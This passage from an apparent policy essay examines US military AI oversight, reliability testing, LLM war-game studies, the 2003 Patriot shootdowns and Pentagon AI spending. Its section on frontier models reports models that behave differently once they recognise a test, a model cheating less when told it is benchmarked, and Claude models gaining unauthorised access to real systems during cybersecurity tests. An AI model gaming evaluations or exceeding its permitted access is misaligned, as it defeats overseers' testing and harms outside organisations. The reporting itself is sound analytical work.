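The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), points out that the Pentagon need not notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

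The directive bans no type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how strict the reviews are.

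These requirements come from the January 2023 text. NSPM-11 ordered an update, due by early September 2026, with a review every year after that. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that he was more concerned that Congress should protect human judgement over the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds said that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

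Congress was meanwhile working on its own rules, and by July 2026 the House draft of the next defence act called for procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The Senate draft was more detailed and, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Most of these provisions concern control and accountability after launch. They would help an investigator work out why a missile hit a bus, but would not by themselves make the missile easier to predict.

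Australia relies on a more general rule. It has committed to reviewing all new weapons and methods of warfare under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article has no special approval stage for autonomous weapons. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, report that Australia had not adopted a framework for governing AI across its defence organisation, although its defence scientists had published a method for managing ethical and legal risks. Devitt and Copeland wanted the government to build legal and ethical checks into how it acquires AI.

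Allied governments describe the human role in different terms. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The word "appropriate" leaves much to the discretion of the people who apply it. The US government has defended the word by arguing, correctly, that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, but this doesn't give testers anything to measure.

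### Assessing models that are not weapons

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools of any kind or systems that aren't weapons. A language model that suggests targets to an officer therefore falls outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. A newer law covers some of these systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to create a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses.

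The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, requirements for documenting how developers built a model, security rules and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment is supposed to depend on the risk of the final use. That is sensible for a general-purpose model, which may be harmless when it drafts a leave form but dangerous when it ranks targets.

The law required the team to be in place by 1 June 2026 and to finish the framework by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its "major" AI systems. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or the department's other functions, and is connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems used only for research or testing do not count.

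Weapons have to pass tests before the military fields them, but under section 1533 the Pentagon may have used a model for years before the model's first required assessment. Other checks, such as security approval, still apply in the meantime. Basumallik and colleagues observe that developers release new frontier models many times a year, which makes a 2028 deadline look slow. They also note that Congress set no minimum level of performance, and that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The duty to assess could cover a popular tool for writing emails but miss a targeting model used by forty specialists.

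The same act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and AGI, which must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing such systems by 31 January 2027. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and as of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed.

### Who does the checking

Requirements like these need staff to carry them out. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's oversight of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, the office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised positions for this work, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.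 The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. Three people were very few for a department of that size, even though the office gives guidance and leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies.

The council that coordinates the work also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the staffing needs, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations.

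The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents in four cases said that no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. Ten selected cases cannot give a rate for all 378, but they show that a principle in a policy document may never become a tested requirement.

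Weapons testing also lost staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to Legis1's report on a separate GAO audit. That is nearly six programmes per position, compared with fewer than one and a half before the cut. Staffing later partly recovered, but the auditors found that the losses had limited the office's capacity to oversee tests.

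Recent policy is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military insists on predictability. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 declared that "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims don't quite match its users'. The formal requirements for weapons remained demanding, but the department was reducing the number of people who could assess whether weapons met them.

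### What testing can prove

Even a fully staffed test office would run into some simple arithmetic. Take the requirement that the missile attack something other than a tank in fewer than 1 launch in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* launches in a row without such a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want 95% confidence need a run so long that luck would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

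0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testers need about 3,000 launches without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a missile fails no more than once in 1,000 launches. The number of launches needed is approximately three divided by the failure rate, so a limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 launches and a limit of 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the total needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit rises to roughly 4,700. Even a missile ten times more reliable than required, failing on average once in 10,000 launches, would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000.

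No army will fire 3,000 expensive missiles to find this out, so testers run most of the trials in simulation and use a small number of real launches to check that the simulation is sound. The directive encourages simulation for retesting software. This keeps the number of launches manageable, but confidence in the results is limited by how accurately the simulation represents tanks, weather and the enemy.

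The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Three thousand perfect launches over a dry plain in daylight would be very weak evidence of how the system would perform in a snowbound town at night. Suppose that ten yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether it is dark, whether there is smoke and whether the enemy is jamming navigation. These make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and showing the 1-in-1,000 limit separately for each would take about three million trials. Thirty such conditions make about 1.07 billion combinations, and trying each one once would take 34 years at one trial a second.

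If testers could draw trials at random from the conditions of the coming war, about 3,000 would be enough to put an upper bound on the average failure rate, however many combinations of conditions there were. But nobody knows those conditions in advance. Even if the missile met the requirement for average failures, it could still fail every time under a combination that came up once in 2,000 launches. An enemy who discovered that combination would try to produce it in every battle.

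Testers can also choose trials that cover every pair of conditions. With thirty yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen trials are enough to include every combination of settings for any two of them. These trials can find faults that appear when two conditions coincide, such as smoke and jamming. They can miss a fault that requires three or more conditions together, and they don't give a useful estimate of how often the weapon will fail.

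Narrow systems are easier to test because fewer conditions can vary. Each yes-or-no condition that an army can fix in advance halves the number of combinations to test. A network that looks for missile launchers in satellite photographs has one kind of input and one kind of output, and analysts can usually agree on whether it was right. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, so nobody can list all the conditions to test. Failure is also harder to define, since two colonels might read the same draft plan and disagree about whether it was good. When the supplier updates the model, the old test results may no longer apply.

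A general model can, however, cost less to test than a narrow system. Testers can put 3,000 questions to a language model in an afternoon for less than the price of one missile. If an army uses the model for only one job, such as sorting maintenance reports into twelve categories, it can test that job thoroughly. Ease of testing is therefore a clearer reason to limit how a system is used than to choose a narrow system. The model still has its other abilities, though, and an unusual report might trigger behaviour that the tests never showed. Testers would need to measure how often this happens.

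Lieutenants couldn't pass a test of this kind either, yet armies put them in charge of thirty people. Armies accept the uncertainty partly because they know from long experience how people fail, and partly because other officers nearby probably won't make the same mistake at the same moment. Copies of a model give much less of that protection, because if testers miss a combination of conditions that makes one copy fail, it is likely to make all of them fail.

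## Whether general AI is less predictable than narrow AI

A narrow system is easier to test, but an officer choosing between two systems also wants to know which will cause fewer surprises in a war. The preference for narrow AI rests on the premise that when two systems do the same task in the same conditions, the people responsible are less able to predict what the more general one will do. Officials mostly took this premise for granted.

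A fair comparison of how predictable general and narrow AI are would give both systems the same task, such as looking for missile launchers in photographs. A model that writes about fuel, weather and treaty law will produce more surprises in a year than a network that only looks for launchers, but much of the difference comes from the variety of work people give the model.

The answer may also depend on whether one is predicting a system's results or its methods. AlphaGo's opponents could be nearly certain that they would lose without having any idea where it would play next. Although AlphaGo was a narrow system, its skill made its methods surprising.

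### How breadth could help or hurt

Suppose a battalion ranks forty supply requests a day by urgency. A narrow program applies a formula to six boxes on a form, so a clerk with a calculator could work out the ranking in advance. A language model reads the whole message, and a sergeant's complaint that the last two requests went missing might or might not move the new one up the list. The model's ranking is harder to predict because the clerk would have to know everything in the messages that could affect it, and by how much.

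Language models also react to differences that ought not to matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play the only nuclear power in a contest between two fictional countries over a resource. The experiment itself varies only the language of the prompt (the rest of the title suggests asking in Japanese), but the models also reacted to how the researchers presented the decision. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. The battalion's formula would give the same ranking however its users described the exercise.

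Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce two different plans. Operators can turn this randomness down, but two officers who word the same question differently may still get different plans.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that general-purpose models fall short of what defence systems require. Safety engineers need a precise statement of what a system is for, they say, and the developers of these models have not supplied one. They add that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from the ways people fail, so an army's long experience of human error is a poor guide. An army that gives a model one job can write that statement itself, but it would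 still have to learn how the model fails.

Breadth can also make a system easier to predict. Suppose someone redesigns the supply form and the urgency box comes through blank. The narrow program might then rank a request for blood below one for printer paper, which nobody would have expected. A model with a fair grasp of the ranking's purpose would put the blood near the top, and the staff could have predicted that without knowing how the model works. Commanders who practise mission command rely on their subordinates' grasp of an order's purpose in much the same way.

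This kind of foresight depends on the system understanding the purpose and acting on it. If it stops doing either, the staff may be slow to notice, because its earlier actions will all have looked sensible.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the experimental evidence on military decisions comes from war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one language model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. The countries were simplified, anonymous versions of real ones, some content with the world order and some not. On each turn, every copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a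 cyberattack or no incident. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing and 28 for non-nuclear violence to 60 for a nuclear action. The results for the scenario with no initial incident were:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
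| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

Average scores are a poor guide to the worst cases. GPT-3.5 has a higher score than GPT-4-Base, although the base model chose nuclear actions about 34 times as often. This is because the score adds up every action, and GPT-3.5 took roughly twice as many, most of them mild. How single runs develop matters more for predictability. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in one turn, and the researchers read through the runs without finding a reliable sign that a jump was coming. Claude 2.0 had significantly fewer of these jumps.

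GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. One of its reasons for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately because nobody would deploy such a model. But the comparison with GPT-4, which launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario, is perhaps the most useful part of the study for judging whether generality makes AI less predictable. The base model was presumably no broader than GPT-4 but behaved far more erratically, so the difference came from training.

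When a model chooses from a menu of actions, its decisions can vary only so much between runs. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead measured how inconsistent models were when they wrote their decisions in free form, which is closer to how a staff officer would use them. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Missing those differences is a serious flaw in an adviser, although it would tend to make the advice easier to predict.

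The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

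Each model had to forecast what its opponent would do, so the games directly tested how predictable the models were, though only to other models. The forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where Claude's missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. The median rating of its most severe action per game rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini, which had noted the pattern, predicted an all-out conventional effort on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, rated 725, which became all-out nuclear war because the game included a small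 chance that an accident would make any action more severe.

Payne points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. There were also too few games to show how much a model's behavior varies in the same situation. Even so, an officer who had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have formed a confident and badly mistaken view of it.

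Aggression is easy to mistake for unpredictability in this research. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games. The models' refusal to concede was alarming, but it was also their most predictable behavior, since none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The results also don't show that newer models are more violent than those of 2024, because Payne's game starts with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, whereas a third of the simulations by Rivera's team started with no incident. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to proliferation and arms control.

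Simulations leave out much of what would surround a model in real use. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, actions take effect at once, and no staff officer reviews, questions or rejects the model's proposals. They describe their work as a proof of concept and warn that small changes to the prompts probably affect the results. It is also hard to know how a model treats the scenario it is given. Rivera's team told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, while the oranium study openly presented a game and got answers that a direct question did not. Neither approach can establish what the same model would do in a real crisis.

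None of these experiments included a narrow system for comparison, so they can't directly test whether general AI is less predictable than narrow AI. They show that a general model's behavior can change sharply when the stakes, the deadline or the framing changes, and that people might not anticipate it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

For narrow systems, there is evidence from war. The US Army's Patriot air defence system uses radar and a computer to track objects in the sky, classify them, and recommend or carry out an attack. In 2003 it did this largely automatically and did very little else.

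On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its descent matched the criteria that a Patriot missile battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

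The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes found by the British board of inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground but had a fault, most likely a power failure that may not have shown in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight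 path changed.

US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The computer had also applied its criteria as written. An engineer could have predicted the classification by testing the computer beforehand with that descent and a silent transponder, but the people in charge had not foreseen that one of their own aircraft would combine the two.

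Less than two weeks later, Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of the human side of the system, reports this 18% error rate as unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Testers would need about 60,000 trials without an error to demonstrate an error rate that low. The record looks excellent per flight but dreadful per shot because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

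The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It judged that Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. The board considered the system a substantial success against missiles, with eight certain or near-certain interceptions and a ninth probable one. Patriot was dependable in the conditions its designers had planned for, but it endangered friendly aircraft when many of them were in the sky.

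The failure was not a complete surprise, because operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and the crews' training did not cover it. Instructors taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and drilled them in routines more than in judgement. It is often possible to learn how a narrow system will fail, but someone still has to tell the people who operate it.

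The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the general intelligence that the computer lacked, but they had a minute to decide, little information and training that discouraged doubt. A language model in their place might have considered that coalition aircraft were coming home that night, but it would have had the same poor information about what was in the air. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, with new software, displays and training to support it. In effect, it wanted to rely more on general judgement and less on the narrow system's classifications.

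### Foreseeing what a frontier model will do

Companies now test their most capable models far more thoroughly than anyone did in 2024. These tests have shown that a model can often detect that it is being tested, a problem Patriot's testers did not face.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), two OpenAI researchers compared the choices six models made in safety tests with similar choices in ordinary use. The models were working as agents on long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests than in ordinary use. This is more reassuring than the reverse, but the test scores still gave the wrong idea of how the models would behave.

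Performance seems to depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated that purpose. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose moved its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved it in the other.

In a smaller experiment, one of the newest models behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version,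 Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The result is compatible with OpenAI's, since the added line told the model both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

One reason to think general AI is less predictable than narrow AI is that a general model can recognise a test and behave differently when it does. A network that finds launchers in photographs may do worse in a war than in a trial because the photographs are different, but not because it recognised the trial. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and change their behaviour during them. A broad enough model can work out from the prompt that it is being tested, even if it has been given a single narrow job.

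Anthropic told Claude models in some cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. In four cases, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The models were running without the safeguards of the public versions, and the false briefing explains much of their behaviour. But the seven-month delay in finding one case doesn't inspire confidence that anyone could foresee such incidents.

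In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

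A prediction based on what a model cannot do can be sound for that model, but it has to be redone for each more capable one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An army that buys a general-purpose model therefore depends on predictions that the model's developer considers uncertain.

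### When the premise holds

The premise that general AI is less predictable than narrow AI is soundest for stable tasks with few kinds of input and few possible answers, such as finding launchers in a standard type of satellite image. It also holds where an army's confidence must rest almost entirely on tests, because a narrow system's results don't depend on whether it can detect that it is being tested. A simple narrow system also has a clear advantage when officers need to foresee exactly how a system will carry out its task, as they do when troops are moving close to a weapon's fire.

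The claim that general AI is less predictable is much weaker where new situations often arise and people care mainly about the result. The officer with the supply requests can accept a ranking that differs slightly from day to day if the blood is always near the top. A formula that gives the same wrong answer every time is predictable only to someone who already knows about the blank box. The case for general systems here rests more on reasoning and everyday experience than on controlled trials. A trial that gave a narrow and a general system the same military task, and asked officers to predict what each would do, would be more useful than another nuclear war game.

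Breadth is also only one of the things that affect predictability. GPT-4 behaved very differently from its base version, which had less training, in the same simulation, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it had a deadline. How developers train a model, what it is allowed to do and how long people have to check its work may matter as much as its breadth. A staff officer can spend an hour checking a surprising supply plan before rejecting it, but the Patriot crew had a minute. With that little time, a general model's mistakes would be no easier to catch than the narrow system's were.

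## What defence money has funded and bought

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent a billion dollars pursuing machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, which suggests that militaries have wanted more than narrow AI. It returned to broad systems several times after that, and since late 2025 the Pentagon has offered general-purpose models to almost everyone who works for it. Spending is usually better evidence of what an organisation wants than speeches are, but it can mislead. Research agencies describe modest projects in grand terms to win money for them, and a contract's advertised value can be far more than the buyer ends up paying.

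### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the 1983 programme, used the failure of a narrow machine to make its case. In a then-recent war, one side had an air defence radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically, however they manoeuvred. The other side had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Four aircraft flew in as a group and turned off in four different directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept the radar jittering around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days even as a crash programme.

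DARPA argued in 1983 that war is unpredictable, so a machine with fixed logic will eventually meet something its designers never considered. Officials later argued that war demands predictable machines, but the radar was entirely predictable and enemy forces took advantage of that.

DARPA therefore wanted computers that could plan and reason with "human-like" ability, and that could also see, understand speech and talk with their users. It envisaged completely autonomous vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. People would have more time to "define objectives" and make the difficult judgements. DARPA thus sought broad, autonomous systems but left goal-setting to people, which is roughly the limit Bob Work set 35 years later.

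The agency expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Its detailed budget for 1984 to 1986 was $295 million, with about 54% for general technology, such as chips, new computer designs and reasoning software, and 16% for military applications. The first three applications were an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage a battle from an aircraft carrier group. They were meant to require advances in the general technology. The Good Science Project, a US research policy group, notes in its history of the three projects that they also had to appeal to the armed services.

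The programme did not produce intelligent machines. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the weak point was software. DARPA had hoped for generic expert systems, programs that could apply stored expert knowledge to many kinds of problem, but the programs that worked were each built for one job. Some of those went into military and commercial use. By the early 1990s the manager in charge of computer design had more or less given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed for its own sake. The programme did well at this, and it helped make massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, practical to use. It ended quietly in June 1993, having spent $1,000,417,775.68.

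DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before the book was finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, though they did not think anyone was hiding much. They had insisted from the start on reaching their own conclusions, and an official history would probably have been less critical of the failure to produce machine intelligence.

DARPA also supported a much narrower project called DART, a program that helps planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies. The military began using it in 1991, and by an often repeated estimate it had saved enough money by 1995 to cover everything DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. I would treat that figure with some caution, since agencies like to publicise such sums. Still, anyone who had watched both projects had good reason to think that narrow AI was more likely to produce results. That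 history makes JASON's 2017 advice to keep AGI spending modest look less timid.

### "Systems that know what they are doing"

DARPA tried again in 2002 with a call for research on cognitive systems. It wanted machines that could reason with large amounts of knowledge, learn from experience, explain themselves, "accept direction" and cope with surprises. It expected such a system to have reactive processes that respond quickly to events, deliberative processes that plan, and reflective processes that observe the system's own behaviour. According to a copy of the announcement's summary kept by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, the result would be "systems that know what they are doing", without the "brittleness" of earlier expert systems. DARPA had made much the same complaint about the radar.

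The call went further towards goal-setting than the 1983 plan had, because these systems were to reason about their goals as well as their surroundings. But a machine can reason about a goal without being free to replace it, just as a lieutenant can see that two orders conflict and ask the captain which matters more. The systems were also required to accept direction, which suggests that DARPA had something like this in mind.

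The best-known project to follow was the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL, which began in 2003. Its largest part, led by the research institute SRI International, was called CALO, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant. CALO was meant to learn how an office worker handled email, meetings and documents, both by watching and by being told. According to press accounts, DARPA spent about $150 million over five years. SRI later spun off a company to develop a commercial assistant, Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Siri could carry out specific tasks, such as setting an alarm or finding a restaurant, but it was far from understanding what it was doing.

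In 2008 DARPA started SyNAPSE, a program to build electronics that worked somewhat like nerve cells and could eventually be scaled up to the size of a mammal's brain while using very little power. IBM, one of the main contractors, received about $53 million. In 2014 it unveiled TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections between them that ran on roughly 70 milliwatts. IBM demonstrated the chip on a narrow task, picking out people, bicycles and cars in video. Matching the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take about 86,000 of these chips, and hardware of that size would not necessarily have general intelligence.

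The Air Force laboratory's 2018 paper on general intelligence was a much smaller effort. Despite its alarming headline, The Next Web's *The US Air Force is working on general artificial intelligence* (2018) explained that Paul Yaworsky had written a conceptual paper without any algorithms. Yaworsky proposed that intelligence has a hierarchical order that a model could capture, but conceded that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build adequate hardware or software for it. On the dangers, he advised readers to "proceed with caution". The paper shows that an Air Force scientist could work on AGI, but it is weak evidence that the Air Force meant to build it.

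DARPA exists to fund long shots, so its programmes don't show what commanders wanted in their units. An artillery officer in 1985 may have had no interest in a machine that could hold a conversation. But the US military as a whole did not object to broad AI systems. It repeatedly funded attempts to build them over several decades, although most of the resulting systems were narrow.

### The agreements of 2025

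By 2025 companies had built broad AI systems with their own money, so the Pentagon no longer had to develop them itself. In June its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. On 14 July the office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted help with agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a result instead of answering a single question.

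The four ceilings add up to $800 million, which is the most the government can pay. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the total depended on whether the office took up all its options.

These agreements have features of both military funding and procurement. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a type of contract that lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside its usual purchasing rules. Formally, then, the money was for development. But the companies had already trained Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without the Pentagon's help, and the new money was for adapting these general-purpose models to defence work. Someone who objects to military funding of AGI research would have less reason to object to these agreements than to Strategic Computing, in which DARPA paid for the basic technology, although the sums were similar.

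### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors were eligible to use it. At first it offered only Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use prevented it.

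The military version of ChatGPT is mostly for clerical work in planning, policy, logistics and administration that involves a lot of documents. Staff can set it up to handle repeated chores such as travel forms. The models are cleared for sensitive information but not for classified information. A separate team, the GenAI.mil Task Force, helps units find uses for the models. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the team had worked on the routines of the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

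Filling in a travel form takes little general intelligence. The Pentagon could have commissioned one narrow program for travel claims, another for supply memos and a third for summarising regulations. Instead, it bought access to three families of models that can do all of these jobs and thousands that nobody has listed. The department treated this breadth as a convenience and worried about its suppliers instead. A source there told Vincent that having several suppliers would prevent the department from becoming dependent on one.

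Clerical work also overlaps with military work. A logistics plan determines which units get fuel, and a policy paper may set the rules for when soldiers can shoot. An error in either could kill people, though somebody would normally have time to notice it first.

### Language models inside Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, brings general-purpose models closer to combat. It combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders what is happening on the battlefield and helps them select targets. The Pentagon calls it a flagship, and its leaders have ordered that it become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own budget line. In 2025 the department raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, well above the combined ceiling of the four agreements with frontier AI companies.

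Maven began with narrow AI. Its original algorithms detected objects such as vehicles in drone video, and image recognition is still a large part of what it does. A language model now lets officers ask questions in ordinary English, and it can summarise reports or combine what several sources contain about a building. An officer may not know which parts of an answer came from an image detector, a database or the language model's interpretation of the material. The military has bought narrow and general AI in one package, so it makes little sense to classify the whole system as one or the other.

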